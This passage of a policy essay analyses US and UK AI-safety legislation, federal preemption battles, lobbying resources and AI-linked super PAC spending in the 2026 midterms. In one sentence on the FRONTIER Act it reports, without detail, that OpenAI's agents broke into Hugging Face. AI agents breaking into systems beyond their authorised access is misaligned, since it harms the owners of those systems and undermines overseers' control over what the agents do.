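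Two legislatures voted to prohibit some releases, and in both cases the governor got the prohibition removed. Illinois went a little further than California in another respect, with a law (SB 315) that will require yearly independent audits from 2028 to check whether companies comply with the safeguards they have adopted.

Anthropic and OpenAI shaped the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, according to Rebecca Kern, a Capitol Forum reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. The influence of safety groups on laws like these is hard to separate from the companies' own wishes. Safety groups put the subject on the agenda, and the companies then had a large say in what the laws required.

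### Attempts to override the states

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a budget bill that got through by one vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. He then offered a five-year version to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who was worried about its effect on children and musicians, with exceptions for both. She accepted, but withdrew her support a day later and moved to strike out the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

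Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once his deal had collapsed. But the opposition was still very broad, because the moratorium threatened many different laws. The Senate Commerce Committee listed laws on political deepfakes, AI-generated sexual images and governments' own use of AI, among others. The opponents included the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI safety. ARI also took part in a petition described in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*. Few of these allies opposed the moratorium because of catastrophic risk.

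A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

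An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration has had some success pressuring states. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia still won his Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

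Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

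### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. In return for preemption, it offered a federal version of the state safety laws with stronger enforcement, whereas earlier proposals had offered opponents of preemption very little.

A discussion draft in Congress would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditors would have had full access to a company's records, staff and systems. The draft also protected whistleblowers and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that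 tests AI models. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. It would have displaced the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

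The campaign against the deal started before anyone outside Congress had the text. In a letter of 21 May, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a coalition urged Trahan to reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws. ARI and its partners collected over 4,000 signatures in Massachusetts. Three days before the draft appeared, ARI began running ads about children and civil rights in Trahan's district, asking voters to phone her (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*).

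More opposition followed within two weeks. ARI helped organise a letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Demand Progress gathered more than 130 groups, including unions and consumer organisations. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for "productive dialogue". Two software trade associations supported the draft.

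People who cared mainly about catastrophic risk were more divided. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of the preemption.

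The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, liked the draft and criticised ARI's campaign. He pointed out that the ads did not discuss the safety provisions and that one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. He doubted that the bill would have passed even without the campaign, but he worried that other politicians might conclude that proposing a compromise on AI safety would get them attacked by safety groups. He also thought that ARI could not easily have acted differently, because it had defeated the 2025 moratorium in alliance with unions and child-safety groups that would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules.

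### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that, after seven weeks of changes, states would lose power over only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft.

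The sponsors also closed a gap in the draft, which had covered companies by revenue. A company with plenty of investment but no sales could have trained a frontier model without any duties. The new bill covers every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties in tiers as revenue and spending on AI rise. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies fall in the top tier, which would need continuous outside assessment. It also notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours.

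The most important addition is an emergency power that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if he finds in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing at which the government has to justify the order. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June, when the same department used export controls against it. The bill would make the emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still use export controls on other grounds.

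The bill became weaker in other respects. It lost the draft's whistleblower protections, and its preemption of state laws no longer expired after three years. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the changes but complained that state laws would lapse at once, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned that Congress might displace state laws before the federal tests and assessors meant to replace them existed.

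ARI probably deserves some credit for the narrower preemption. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, said the bill had improved thanks to researchers, experts and civil society advocates. But he did not distinguish the effect of ads from that of technical comments, and the sponsors had other reasons to toughen the bill. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month, which made an emergency power much easier to defend.

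The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in force. The new version would also let officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

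As of December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and the leading proposal has moved a long way towards ARI's position since June. The elections explain at least the latest of those changes. Any bill would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his administration has asked for much lighter rules than Trahan's.

### What developers must do

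The table compares the main duties in each text, and any power to keep a model from being built or released.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; yearly audits | Release prohibited if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53, California | Law | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None |
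| RAISE Act, New York | Law, taking effect on 1 January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports | None; the rewrite removed it |
| SB 315, Illinois | Law | Similar, with yearly audits from 2028 | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split up | Published framework, incident reports, audits every six months | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee | Published framework, incident reports, yearly audits; continuous assessment for the largest | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days |

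All three state laws require companies to disclose information and follow their own published plans. None of them sets a minimum level of safety, which made a large difference in the racing model. A company can comply with all three and still build superintelligence as fast as it likes, as long as it describes its precautions and reports what goes wrong. Disclosure may still lead to stronger rules later, since a legislature that receives incident reports will know more about what to prohibit.

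Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would depend on someone noticing the danger in time. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that only the auditors of the five or so largest companies would have to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, who would not have to act. The bill also gives officials no funding and no power to demand documents when they investigate an incident.

A proposal from Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would limit who may build AI by requiring companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. The proposal is still an outline, and no safety campaign has yet brought a similar one close to a vote.

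### The case for a single national rule

Opponents of state laws say that a company operating across the country cannot follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers said that some laws create a direct conflict by requiring online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

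The problem is real, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it. Schruers's example concerns children's online safety, and the bill leaves states free to protect minors. Most of the 131 laws do not concern how developers manage catastrophic risk. The three state laws that do are already similar, partly because the companies lobbied for them to match. Alan Butler of EPIC said in the same debate that Congress should adopt the strongest state protections, and that courts can already set aside a state law that directly conflicts with a federal one.

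CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It also predates the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the question to a few large developers.

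The cost to small firms is a fair objection to laws that cover everyone who uses AI, such as Colorado's original act. Schruers warned that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. The cost to small firms is a weak objection to SB 53, whose heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum revenue for its basic duties, but a company that can pay for a 10^26-operation training run can afford a transparency report.

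Others appeal to competition with China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, organised a letter that also linked a temporary federal framework to innovation and national security.

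Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, answered this kind of argument by estimating that a strict federal regime would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. He was campaigning for that regime, so his figure deserves the same caution as CCIA's. But the laws that have passed are much lighter than the one he wanted, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework could make the United States lose its lead. The argument about China would be much stronger against a law that delayed or prohibited training. Safety groups therefore face a trade-off, because the rules easiest to defend against this objection also restrain developers least.

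### Briefings in Britain

ControlAI's work in Britain shows that a small group can reach many legislators by asking for meetings. By its own account, one staff member briefed more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The total has since passed 150.

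By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement. They said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the UK government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Even if all of them sat at Westminster, 100 signatories would make up only about 7% of the two houses.

A politician risks very little by signing this statement. Labour had promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was repeating party policy. Signing did not commit anyone to supporting a particular bill, let alone to voting against the government. ControlAI's totals also do not show how many signatories would have agreed with the statement before the briefing.

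Signatures help a campaign find people who will do more. An MP who has signed can ask a question in Parliament or sponsor a bill, as Alex Sobel did in September 2026. Once politicians have taken a public position, journalists and constituents can ask them what they have done about it. So far, the campaign has produced many informed legislators and a private member's bill that will probably not pass, but no new duties for British developers.

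### Researchers, advocates and money

Green-Lowe thought that the American movement had far too few people doing this kind of work. In 2025 he counted 202.5 full-time researchers in US AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He sorted people by job title, using organisations' websites and employees' LinkedIn pages. A "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, for instance, and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion to their organisation's work, and left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and most professors.

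He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, which was running out of money. If all ten were advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1 to 1. He considered the objection that researchers do some advocacy too. If 200 of them spent a tenth of their time on it, at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate, they would add the equivalent of ten advocates and subtract the equivalent of twenty researchers. That would leave about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to 1.

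He acknowledged that the count is approximate. He relied on quick judgements, did not publish the list, and had an obvious interest in concluding that donors should fund more advocates. The count is also out of date, because much more money has since gone into AI politics. But his errors would have to be very large to reverse the ratio.

The ratio alone does not show that researchers should change jobs. Green-Lowe compared the field to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors, arguing that research helps only by making advocates more effective, so a small team of advocates cannot use much of it. This argument holds for papers that no official will read. It is weaker for research that goes into a bill, because some bills have problems that more lobbyists would not fix. SB 1047 lost its first central requirement partly because nobody knew how to meet it, and the FRONTIER Act relies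 on tests and auditors that do not exist yet.

Developers have much more money for lobbying than safety organisations do. According to federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million and Meta about $26 million, although Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, Green-Lowe's 56 advocates would cost about $11 million. These figures are not directly comparable, because federal disclosures cover direct contact with officials but leave out ads, petitions and most work in the states. They would include little of ARI's campaign against Trahan's draft. Anthropic also complicates the comparison, because the political network connected to ARI has received money from the company.

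Having less money than opponents may be a smaller disadvantage in lobbying than it seems. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, using more than 300 interviews, and found almost no correlation between a side's resources and its success. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years.

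They did not conclude that money is useless. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, which evened out the resources, and wealthy interests had already shaped the policies that others were trying to change. Whoever defended the status quo had the main advantage.

This fits the record on AI well. With SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, safety groups were trying to change the law, and opponents needed only one governor to object. In the fight over preemption, the roles were reversed because states such as Colorado already had AI laws. Industry had to get a bill through Congress, and safety groups could win by helping to block it. They did so in 2025 with the support of 99 senators, many of whom had no particular interest in catastrophic risk. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act or any stronger federal law will have the same advantage. A movement that mainly wants to protect state disclosure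 rules can therefore expect to do well, but getting Congress to halt AI development would be much harder.

Money can also buy access, though access does not guarantee a result. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns, but only some offices, chosen at random, were told this. The others were told only that the visitors were local constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5% of cases when the office knew about the donations and 2.4% when it did not.

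Those percentages come from about eight meetings in one group and three in the other, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also measured who came to a meeting, not how anyone voted afterwards. Still, it suggests that a safety group with no donors will often explain its case to junior staff, so even a group that only wants to lobby has a reason to think about elections.

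## Spending money on elections

In 2022, donors who worried about advanced AI tried to elect one of their own, Carrick Flynn, to Congress. Flynn had co-founded the research group GovAI and written about superintelligence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, mainly on preventing pandemics. Much of his campaign money came from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom fear AI.

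### Carrick Flynn and FTX

Flynn's largest backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11 million on the race. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) estimates that individual effective altruists gave about $900,000 more. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 38% of the vote, and Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 19%.

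Carrick Flynn's supporters took his defeat fairly well. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022) argued that his weaknesses were mostly avoidable. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections and had few local allies. The post said he would probably have won if he had held local office first. Opponents had attacked him as a tool of the crypto industry and hardly mentioned effective altruism. The post took this as evidence that running candidates need not damage the movement's reputation.

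A local Democratic organiser replied that the campaign had looked much worse from Oregon. Flynn's federal donation records listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family, while Salinas received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. Television viewers often saw three of his ads in an hour and still asked what he had done. Near the end, Protect Our Future ran attack ads suggesting that a drug company had financed Salinas's campaign, when it had contributed $250. The organiser feared that the ads would help the Republican in November, but Salinas narrowly won. The blogger Klee, who sympathised with effective altruism and put the total cost at about $14 million, thought the movement had handled its first attempt at electoral politics badly.

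Stein-Perlman complained that donors had rushed in without asking how likely their money was to change the result. He guessed that each extra dollar in a race like this had about a 1 in 500 million chance of doing so. At that rate, the $900,000 from individuals would have raised Flynn's chances by about 0.2 percentage points, and the $11 million by about 2. He still considered the donations reasonable, because a committed member of Congress could do so much good. One commenter added that money given directly to a campaign achieves more than the same amount spent by a super PAC, since it can pay for staff and buys television time at lower rates.

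FTX collapsed in November 2022, six months after the primary. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said that he had paid for political donations with customers' money, and FTX's new managers asked politicians to return what they had received. Bankman-Fried did the movement far more harm than the attacks on a candidate that the optimistic post-mortem had considered. He had been effective altruism's most famous example of getting rich to give money away, so critics could now associate the movement with fraud.

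Nobody can say how much of this damage spread to AI safety. Three states still passed safety laws, and new donors gave far more than Bankman-Fried had spent on Flynn. But the association was still a liability in 2026, when Leicht warned that a close-knit cluster of funders in the style of effective altruism would be easy for opponents to attack.

### The committees of 2026

The AI industry organised first, through Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour a single federal framework for AI that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, a Republican arm, American Mission, and an advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its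 donors. According to Citation Needed's tracker, Leading the Future explicitly copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it.

Fairshake talked about whatever voters cared about and left crypto out. Leading the Future planned to leave AI out in the same way and run ads on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A vote for one of its candidates is therefore weak evidence of what the voter thinks of AI.

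Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run Public First. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and its advocacy nonprofit, Public First Action, supplies most of the money for both. The nonprofit has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

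*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending the company's $40 million donation on elections. Filings show that Public First Action passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs, which under that condition must have come from other donors. The condition probably made less difference than it seems to, because Anthropic's money could pay for lobbying and public education, freeing other donations for campaigns.

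Anthropic's staff gave to election work directly. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the network's central super PAC had raised $4.91 million by the end of September, about $3.15 million of it from people who listed Anthropic as their employer. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, gave $400,000 to the super PAC and $100,000 to each of the two party arms.

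Two smaller groups tried to punish the AI industry's political allies. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded in June 2026, draws on tech workers and teachers' unions and wants to make taking the industry's money a political liability for candidates. It had nearly $400,000 at mid-year, according to Axios. Tomorrow Together is run by Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classes both groups as populists, who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

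The two large networks sometimes agree about candidates. Both supported Kevin Hern, the front-runner in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries, both opposed progressive Democrats who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology. Public First therefore does not always support the candidate who would regulate AI most.

### Adding up the money

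Published totals for AI spending on the midterms differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. Transformer's tracker uses federal filings to count independent expenditures, which are money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It covers a chosen list of committees, according to its *About This Tracker* page. A Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit gives much higher figures for the two main networks, and its figure for Public First's network comes from Public First itself. The total in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, comes from another tracker.

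| Total | Who spent it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First | The midterms, by the group's own count |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | The midterms |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs on Transformer's list | Independent expenditures in federal races, to 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PACs counted by Tech Influence Watch | 68 House and Senate seats |
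| $50.7 million | Public First and Leading the Future | Primaries only, as counted by Sledge |

The filings on the primaries are fairly consistent. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on them, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That leaves about $23.3 million of Sledge's total for Public First. The network's two party arms reported $26.4 million of independent expenditures over the whole election cycle, so they must have spent most of it before the general election.

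Those filings still fall about $37 million short of the $63 million Public First says it spent. About $3.5 million of the difference was spent through a separate committee for Scott Wiener, which Transformer leaves out of its total. The nonprofit's issue advertising and running costs may explain much of the rest.

Leading the Future's figures are harder to reconcile. Stan cites an estimate of about $10 million for its general election spending, which would bring its total to roughly $37 million. Bloomberg's $54 million may also include state races, such as the $2 million or more the network spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. The tracker's $27.9 million for the industry side looks too low. For example, it lists $3.2 million for the Republican candidate in South Carolina, while press reports give $4.8 million.

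Committees that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million on federal races, more than the industry's total even after it was corrected to $37 million. Around $18 million of the $44.4 million seems to have come from groups outside Public First's two party arms, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

But AI-focused committees handle only part of the industry's political money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million during the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Meta planned to put $65 million into state contests. Elon Musk, whose interests go well beyond AI, spent more than $445 million.

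### The New York primary

Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. He proposed mandatory safety tests for the most capable models and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future chose him as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Its ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and accepting donations from its employees, and did not argue against regulating AI.

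The network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Safety-minded super PACs spent over $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. More than $13 million came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, $3.3 million from a committee funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, which has support from AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. Employees of AI companies gave another $450,000 directly to his campaign.

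Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35% to 39%, with most of the votes counted. Bores had more than twice as much money behind him as his industry opponents did, but Lasher also had support from outside the industry. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, which brought the outside money on Lasher's side to about $18 million and left the two sides close to level. Lasher had also started well ahead, and he had the endorsements of the governor and of his mentor, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler.

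The attack may instead have helped Bores by making him famous. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November 2025, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% on the day before the vote. Part of that rise came from other candidates dropping out of contention, since Lasher's odds also went up, from 61% to 68%. Counting only the two of them, Bores's share rose from 14% to 31%. He also gained in the polls, from nine points behind in April to within four points in May, and some polls put him ahead. Press coverage of the attacks, the safety groups' ads and ordinary campaigning all happened over the same months, so nobody can say which of them helped him.

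The industry did not get a compliant congressman either. Lasher had supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either. Safety groups spent $19 million on a race between two candidates who both wanted to regulate AI. Bores knew much more about frontier models, which might have mattered in committee, but the choice was less important than one would guess from the sums spent.

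The effects on donors were clearer. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future won the New York race and then mostly avoided similar contests.

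### California, Colorado and South Carolina

Two other candidates who had written state AI laws did win seats in Congress. One of them, Scott Wiener, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held for decades, helped by $3.5 million that Public First Action gave to a committee backing him. He had represented the city in the state senate for years, so he had little need for ads to introduce him to voters.

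Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, won a swing seat after putting his record on AI at the centre of his campaign. His win is better evidence than Wiener's that writing an AI law need not end a politician's career. But Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, so a Democrat with no record on AI might have won too.

The South Carolina Senate race was the industry's most embarrassing loss. Committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Carson said the result showed that supporting data centres cannot help a candidate. But the committees spent the money because Graham was already in trouble, and Andrews also campaigned on children's online safety. The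 ads may not have lost Graham any votes.

### Why win rates say little

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%), compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when Bloomberg published the figures. These numbers mainly reflect which races each network entered. Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats and often backed favourites in the primaries. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists several, including Hern and Julia Letlow, who was the front-runner for a Senate seat in Louisiana.

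Suppose that a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance, and that its money has no effect at all. The expected number of wins is

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 39.2 + 2 = 41.2.

So an invented network with no influence on any election would do about as well as Leading the Future did. If its money instead raised the chance of winning each contested seat from 25% to 35%, the expected total would rise to 42. Luck alone would typically move the total by about one and a half seats in either direction, so even this fairly large effect could not be detected from the win rate.

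The lower rate of Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, is just as hard to interpret. Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect in a Democratic wave. More than half of the $7.88 million listed in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) went to four Republicans who lost in November. In line with the national swing, one of them, Scott Singer, lost in Florida to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry's network, Leading the Future, had supported.

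The same caution applies to the populist groups' perfect record. Gage counts 11 wins out of 11 against the candidates they targeted, but both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so the national swing against Republicans does not explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent $712,000 against Gomez and $300,000 supporting Gonzales-Torres, but one result cannot show that the money decided the race.

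Winning also does not guarantee influence over policy. After taking the industry's help, Donalds came out in favour of state AI laws that Leading the Future's funders oppose. But a group that supports a safe incumbent may only want a chance to make its case afterwards. The 2016 experiment on meetings with congressional offices suggests that donors get better access, and a few sympathetic members can be enough to delay or weaken a bill. Spending on safe seats could therefore influence policy even if it doesn't change any election results.

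### Whether campaigns change votes

Experiments give better evidence than win rates because researchers can compare voters a campaign contacted with similar voters it did not contact. The best-known review, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero.

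Experiments found that campaign contact rarely persuaded voters, with two exceptions. Some campaigns succeeded when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to identify people who might change their minds. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect faded before the vote. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and letters, so the result is less certain for the television ads that super PACs mainly buy.

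Primaries differ from general elections because the candidates belong to the same party, so voters cannot use the party label to decide. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries. Little-known candidates probably have the most to gain, because voters may first learn about them from an ad. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for concentrating on primaries, where it thought it could build name recognition. Bores's rise in the polls and Flynn's second place are consistent with this, though neither won.

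Money often fails in primaries too, especially when voters already know the candidates. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) compared advertising in several Senate primaries:

| State | Advertising for the loser | Advertising for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (Democratic) | $52 million | $5.2 million | 48.5% to 47.5% |
| Minnesota (Democratic) | $13.8 million | $3.3 million | Won by 20 points |
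| Illinois (Democratic) | $21.8 million | $12.4 million | 40% to 33% |
| Texas (Republican runoff) | $58.8 million | $8.2 million | 64% to 36% |

These races show that a seven-to-one or ten-to-one spending advantage is not always enough to win. Axios picked them because the bigger spender lost, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

For a safety organisation, the evidence favours spending early on little-known candidates in open primaries and counts against spending large sums late in a general election. Public First and its allies chose the right kind of race in New York, but they spent much of their money near the end, when many voters had presumably heard a lot about both men.

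### Counter-spending

Leicht argues that concentrated political money is partly self-defeating. If a few organisations with similar views control most of the safety movement's funds, opponents can easily identify them, raise money against them and run ads about them. Each side also wants to deny the other a victory, so both spend in the same districts. He thinks the side opposing a candidate can succeed with a fraction of the other side's money.

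He is more worried about the effect on politicians. Once both networks enter a race, the race becomes about AI, and candidates learn that saying something thoughtful about it attracts millions of dollars in attack ads. In the summer of 2026, he wrote that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take any position on AI.

The first part of this argument only partly fits New York, where the industry spent first and its $8 million drew more than twice as much from the other side. The attack on Bores also helped turn OpenAI staff against the company's biggest named donor to Leading the Future. Counter-spending is a real danger, but in 2026 it hurt the industry at least as much as the safety movement.

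The second part looks weaker after November. Dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the technology industry, so the money evidently did not scare politicians off AI as a whole. They may still avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. Opposing a data centre is popular with local voters, but a candidate who proposes licences for frontier models may gain few votes and still attract a hostile super PAC.

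The usual reply to Leicht is that staying out of elections would let the AI industry influence them unopposed. Leading the Future existed before Public First, and it chose Bores as a target because of his work on AI. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto, and his defeat was a warning to other politicians. By July 2025 Congress had passed a law the crypto industry wanted. If nobody had defended Bores, he might have lost heavily, and his defeat might have served as a similar warning about AI.

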